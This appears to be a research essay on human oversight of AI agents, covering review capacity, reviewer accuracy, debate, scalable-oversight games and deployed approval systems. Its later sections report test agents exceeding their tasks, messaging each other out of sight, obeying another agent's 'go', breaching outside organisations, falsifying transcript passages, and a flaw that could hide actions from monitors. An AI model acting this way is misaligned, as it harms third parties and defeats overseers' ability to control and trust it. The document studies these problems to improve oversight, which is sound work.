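DeepMind's agents had a tool for reporting cheating, but nobody was monitoring it. A person who read the reports would still have had to work out which complaints were right, so people's capacity to correct AI depends on judgement as well as time. Researchers measure this judgement by giving people AI work with known errors and counting how many of the errors they find.

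### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks a day and gets ten of them wrong. Its supervisors have time to check 200 tasks, and they catch 70% of the errors in those. The number of errors they catch depends heavily on which 200 tasks they choose.

| Tasks the supervisors check | Errors in those tasks | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 at random | 2 | 1.4 |
| The riskiest fifth, if it holds 80% of the errors | 8 | 5.6 |
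| A supposedly riskiest fifth that holds 5% of the errors | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Supervisors who checked tasks at random and never missed an error would catch two errors a day, fewer than half as many as supervisors who miss 30% of errors but check the riskiest tasks. However, someone has to rank the tasks by risk before the review starts, and that ranking is a standing rule that can be wrong about many tasks at once. Bookings made under the hospital's faulty definition of "waiting" looked routine, so a sensible risk ranking would probably have put them among the 800 tasks that nobody checks.

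### How many errors people catch

The 70% in the illustration is high for people who lack expertise in the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 online participants four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right.

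Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's first answers. Each participant faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. At a catch rate of 38%, the supervisors in the illustration would catch three of the eight errors in the riskiest fifth.

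People also miss errors in work they requested themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a defect that caused no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these hidden defects. They ran generic checks that produced no evidence either way, or saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

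Expert reviewers may not agree on what counts as an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields looked for major methodological errors in 40 data analyses by AI agents, with three reviewers per analysis. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers who disagree this much can't act as the single consistent mentor that the proofs about asking for help assume.

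Errors in these experiments are also much more common than 1%. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research showing that people detect a signal less often as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a similar effect in an AI model that checked financial summaries in which 30% of the figures were wrong. When the researchers told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. That experiment involved no people, but supervisors who have found no errors for a week have the same reason to check less.

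### What AI reviewers miss

Supervisors can run several AI reviewers at once. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. This is good evidence for task-by-task input, because people can add AI reviewers without hiring anyone. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, though, which people would also have to read. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports lower detection rates, between 45% and 50%, for errors planted in real papers.

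The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. A reviewer has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same difficulty in computer code. AI reviewers caught anywhere from 0% to 100% of planted bugs, depending on the model and on whether the bug was visible in the code itself. One program divided insurance premiums by a fixed 365 days, which looks correct to a reviewer who doesn't know that the industry's convention is to use the actual number of days.

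This supports the critics, because people have to state such conventions before a reviewer can use them. A hospital might have a rule that no nurse works a late shift followed by an early one. If nobody has written it down, an AI reviewer may approve every roster that breaks it.

### Knowing which tasks to check

The illustration assumed that the riskiest fifth of the tasks holds 80% of the errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides data for estimating a real figure. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI model judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI model searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of its attempts that agreed.

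The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

By these figures, the 280 sentences, 15% of the total, contained about 111 of the model's 236 errors, or 47%. If a risk score worked equally well in the illustration, the riskiest fifth would contain about half the errors, and the supervisors would catch about 3.5 a day. That is well above the 1.4 from random checks but well below 5.6.

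Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same method on a wider range of questions and gained almost nothing. More than 420 people answered 1,886 questions covering general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. Together, people and the model, GPT-5-mini, were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have raised the model's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points.

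On the three sets of questions about deception, the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. In the illustration, the fifth rated riskiest would then be a random fifth, and the supervisors would be back to catching 1.4 errors. This is discouraging because people could have helped on two of those sets, where they and the model tended to get different questions wrong, but the confidence scores couldn't identify which questions to send them. On one of the two, people slightly beat the model (83.3% against 81.7%). Xu and colleagues' participants were not experts, and experts might have added more.

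A poor ranking also wastes people's time. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates AI agents together with the people who review their work. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems in that evaluation differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. But to reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 tasks a day, that is a difference of 96 reviews a day.

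People can also rank the tasks themselves. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading everything and concluded that they couldn't finish. They then proposed checking unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. That is a reasonable guess, but these checks would miss an AI that took two marks off every student who wrote in dialect.

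Supervisors can test their ranking by using some of their checks on tasks ranked as safe. In the illustration, they might check 40 a day at random from the 800 outside the riskiest fifth. They would find an error about every two weeks if the ranking works and those 800 contain two errors, but every three or four days if the ranking is useless and they contain eight. A month or two of such checks would usually reveal a useless ranking, though the errors would continue in the meantime.

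### Help from an AI assistant

Proponents argue that assistants can increase people's capacity to make corrections by doing the tedious part of a check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports evidence for this. Reviewers checked court filings against a list of legal requirements, in cases where a creditor or other claimant asks to win because the defendant never responded. The assistant alone did better than unassisted people on every requirement, but people using the assistant generally did better than either. They followed some wrong recommendations, but lost less accuracy from those than they gained from the right ones.

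In medicine, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without an AI model. Their accuracy fell in only 0.6% of observations after they saw the model's output. The model's developers reported this figure, which depends on how often the model was wrong.

Critics reply that people then have to check the assistant, and that they do this badly. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers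 were affected less, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to sway. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice changed their answer on whether the figure was above 25% in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and leading them to abandon a right answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but when they gave in under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

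Part of the difference between these results comes from whether the person or the AI is better at the task alone. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Recchia and colleagues add that the combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better, and showed no average loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Later trials with doctors fit the same pattern. In two that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors with an AI model did better than doctors with conventional resources but not clearly better than the model alone.

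The kind of help also matters. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on sentences where their fact-checking model was unsure. When raters saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences the model had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the model had judged wrongly, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

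When raters saw only the search results and quotations that the model had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's hidden verdict was right. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it. When a majority vote of these raters decided the uncertain sentences, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. These results favor showing supervisors the evidence an assistant finds but not its verdict.

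This improvement took about 100 hours of rating, because raters managed about 15 sentences an hour and each of the 280 uncertain sentences needed five or six ratings. The work corrected a net 69 of the model's errors, at about an hour and a half each. The evidence also stopped helping later, when the same pool of raters had become better at the job without help. By then, showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A rule about what an assistant may show its user therefore needs review as the user learns.

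An assistant can also have faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a team that added a daily AI "observer" to criticise the output of its agent system. The observer found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also had two bugs, one of which made it report that a complete text was cut off. The evidence is one team's log, not a controlled trial, but it gives a concrete example of why the critics expect the checker to need checking too.

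### Hearing the AI's own case

Some supervisors will learn about a task mainly from the AI that did it. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the model's answer a 53% chance of being right before they talked to the model and 81% afterwards. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

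Researchers have proposed debate as a remedy. Two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and a person decides who is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people, using claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief about the subject.

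Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, on decisions where guessing would have been right half the time. People in a comparison group didn't improve with a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer that was as likely to be false as true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, 65.3%.

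Participants' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Supervisors could act on these high-confidence judgements and refer the rest to someone else, if anyone else were available.

An AI can be very persuasive to a supervisor who hears only its side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's views on British policy questions more than champion debaters did. More important for oversight, listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the speaker had lied, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

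In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes. Jain and colleagues' raters checked about 25 sentences an hour when they worked through the full set, so a supervisor would need about an hour and a half to check those claims. When the AI was limited to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the debaters. A hospital could likewise limit its agent to a short written case for each request. But Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners were discussing political opinions, didn't know whether their partner was an AI, and weren't assigned to find its mistakes, so a trained supervisor might be harder to persuade.

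### When the AI is more capable than its overseer

In all these experiments, people checked systems of one fixed ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows, using AI models in both roles. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the system trying to escape oversight is rated G points above its overseer at the game in question, the overseer's chance of winning is

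1 / (1 + 10^(G/400))

This gives 50% for equal ratings, 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400. Each model also had a general rating, based on people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating to see how much a model's general ability helped it as an overseer and as an evader. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher than the overseer's.

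| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a gap of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who among them is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate held up best because stronger models were better judges but not better debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mostly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot.

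Engels and colleagues also studied chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. If the strongest model is 400 points above the trusted one and overseeing is exactly as hard as evading oversight, a single overseer succeeds 9% of the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, and since both must succeed, the chain works only 6% of the time. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, one stage succeeds 50% of the time and a two-stage chain 58%. A chain therefore helps only when overseeing is much easier than evading oversight.

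No people took part in these games, and the models in the evader's role were trying to win, unlike an ordinary booking agent. The direction of the result still matters because people's abilities stay roughly constant while models improve. Proponents can point to a finding, cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise but are also better critics. If so, the assistants would improve along with the agents.

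Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges suggest that developers can't rely on debate to help the weaker models at the start of a chain. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Before using a small model as the first overseer, developers would have to test whether debate makes it more or less accurate, using questions whose answers people already know.

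## Approval, review and correction in deployed systems

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked its user before it wrote any file or ran any command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. This was task-by-task input, with a person deciding on each action. On several subscription plans, an automated check now makes most of those decisions, and Anthropic has published the data behind the change.

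### What people do with approval requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic's engineers blame the high approval rate on "approval fatigue", which the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

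A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, in each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that the check let through, so requiring both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

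The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been more careless. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. But neither point explains why testers did worse as a session went on, which earlier research on rare signals would predict.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's working database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the one with testers because users chose their own settings, possibly to suit the risk of the work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

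Users rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure is over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which summarises Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Anthropic study interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that the product asked for approval by default, so some users may have been slow to find the setting they preferred all along.

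Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as Blockchain News reports from the same data. They seem to have switched from judging each step to watching for trouble. This is still task-by-task input and may be a better use of their attention, but it only works while they are watching. The longest sessions now run for more than forty minutes without human intervention, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

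By June 2026, nearly half the active users of the command-line version had already written standing permissions in place of the requests, many of them broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The usual alternative to the automated check is therefore a user's own rough, untested rules, and much less often careful human judgement.

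### One check for every action

The new check is a bounding rule meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own computing environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Under a small set of fixed limits, the check should never approve certain acts, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even when the user asks for them. The user then has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

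In one of Anthropic's internal examples, an agent tried to stop about two thousand machines' worth of running processes, which would have destroyed training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. The check caught the attempt, but an employee who had already approved eighty harmless requests that day might well have approved it.

A gap in the check is open for every user until somebody finds it, as critics would expect of a standing rule. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used artificial attacks to search for such gaps. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7% across both sets of attacks. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

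So the repair did some damage for every user, but it also reached every user, and nobody can retrain every user in two weeks. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, the testers would have let about 864 through and the check about 110. The commands the check let through would have to be nearly eight times as harmful on average as those the testers let through for the total harm to be equal. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

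### Reviewing twice as much work

Unlike approval of single actions, code review covers finished work. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before somebody merges it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

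The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as holidays. But developers chose when to start, and if one decided to work longer hours in the same month, the comparison could still attribute the effect of those hours to AI.

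The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In the study's main estimate, AI accounts for only part of this increase, a rise of about 46%, and some stricter methods gave less. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
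| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 a year later. If the shares in the table apply to those two dates, people reviewed about 89 of the 100 and 211 of the 310. That is far more reviewing than before, although much of it was approval without comment. The number that no person reviewed still rose from about 11 to 99.

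Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, but AI-written ones were as likely to be merged as others of similar size by the same author. The share that someone later undid fell slightly. Developers didn't follow AI-written changes with bug fixes any more often than with new features.

A steady revert rate could mean that the automated reviewers catch what people used to catch, or that people never caught much. It could also mean that more faults get through and people notice a smaller share of them. Suppose that 2% of changes used to be faulty and that people noticed and reverted half of these, giving a revert rate of 1%. If 4% are now faulty and people notice and revert a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of all changes that are faulty and stay in the program has tripled from 1% to 3%. With 3.1 times as many changes,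 the number of faulty changes left in the program has grown about ninefold.

He and colleagues reasonably interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that the company may have labelled mainly its safer changes as AI-written, and that reverts do not capture outages or code that is hard to maintain. The company could check whether quality dropped by having experts examine a random sample of merged changes, or by planting faults, as researchers do in the experiments on reviewers. It prioritised good conditions for AI and did not limit spending, so other companies may gain less output and have less to review.

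Elsewhere, the people who produce the most get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software openly. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that rate hardly changed after early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors account for it. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Part of the difference between them and other contributors therefore predates the agents.

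*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. About two thirds of them came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved these contributors' AI-assisted work faster and with less scrutiny than core members' work, even though these contributors know the code least. The reverse was true of work that people wrote without AI.

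### Narrow tasks with wide effects

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent had one narrow task and was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found ways to message one another through a shared internal service and to reach the internet. Two AI risk research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 in the attack.

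Each task's instructions were as narrow as a proponent of task-by-task input could want. The trouble came from rules and rewards that applied across tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, some of which may have no solution, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents rarely gave up, and they had not been taught to stop and report that a task was impossible. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded agents for getting answers by improper means. One missing rule and one faulty reward affected hundreds of separate tasks, as the critics expect when standing rules contain errors.

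Agents also spread errors to each other. One agent hesitated because it judged an action to be outside its task, but went ahead after another agent with no authority over it posted a "go" message. Other agents recognised that the project was wrong and refused to join. Copies of the same models therefore differed in how firmly they followed the rule about whose instructions count.

### How long correction took

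The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own accounts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the June alert, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages that the government released. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) covers the American case.

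| What OpenAI's agents did | When | When OpenAI noticed | When outsiders learned of it | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | From 12 May | One team in late May; a security alert on 27 June | 5 August | OpenAI rebuilt the shared service by 8 July, but agents were back online that day |
| Entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | The agency confirmed the weakness by 15 September and strengthened its systems |
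| Broke into Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 19 July | OpenAI's role on 21 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model and paused some training |
| Went beyond their instructions on US government websites | Summer | In a later review | 25 September | OpenAI warned the agencies |
| Gained limited internet access from a training run | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |

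In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion, which turned up in a retrospective review of billions of runs. It then took 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff picked up the message a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the intrusion. Faster detection would not have removed the last 34 of those days, because OpenAI had already recorded the incident by then. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

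The agency hadn't noticed the intrusion either, and the Australian government is investigating why its systems missed it, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. The portal held combined figures on health care use and no individual medical histories, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The harm was therefore small, but the delay would have been the same if the portal had held more sensitive data.

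Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and made it public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security staff saw suspicious activity in their own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

OpenAI's staff had noticed part of the problem much earlier. In May, one team saw agents leaving messages. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the message board, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. When the shared service failed in early July, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials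 and rebuilt the service, and the tests then resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board, so they fixed weaknesses in the service without addressing what the agents were using it for. In Christiano's terms, the delay began in May, which gave agents two months to make a great many decisions.

Other companies have had similar incidents. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations in tests dating back to April. The public may therefore have learned of the earliest breach up to four months after it happened. Jose and Thomas add that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents.

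### How far to trust the record

These are only the incidents that somebody noticed. In July, OpenAI knew of one victim of this kind. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of that increase came from a wider search through old records, and nobody knows how many cases the search missed. The delays in the table have the same bias, since a mistake that nobody has found yet has a longer delay than any of them.

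The settings also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI tested its models under reduced safeguards to learn what they could do, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that models in development may not have finished their safety training. When OpenAI reran the cybersecurity test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some comparisons, by a factor of more than 100. Customers' agents are therefore probably much less prone to such acts. Still, the affected organisations were outside the laboratory and had not consented.

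The companies also control most of the evidence. METR took no payment from OpenAI and praised its openness, but OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without explanation. The volume of material was a harder problem. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. At ten seconds each, the messages and files alone would take 194 hours to read, more than the 144 hours that three people work in six eight-hour days. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small passages that the agents had falsified.

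### Stopping and starting again

OpenAI's most effective correction was to stop its agents. On 19 July it began shutting down the tests, and it later paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release and held back its largest planned training run. It also now requires responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on duty let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to establish that it was false to let the test continue.

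OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has tuned its monitors with knowledge of what the agents did. The September incident was a better test, since nobody knew about it in advance. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the act to 20 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which would also put the start on 20 September. Condon says the decision came hours after the disclosures of 25 September, so the wider pause may have begun a few days later than OpenAI's count implies. Either way, OpenAI responded within days,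 compared with more than a week in July and almost three months in Australia.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI closed before it restarted training without internet access. OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

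These corrections support the proponents, because people noticed a problem, stopped it and changed the rules. But unlike most users, OpenAI could stop thousands of agents at once, and nobody outside the company depended on their work. A hospital group that switched off its booking agent for 11 days would have to find staff to make 22,000 decisions by hand, or leave patients waiting.

September's halt was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company expects to have to pause again. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood say they have not verified the fixes.
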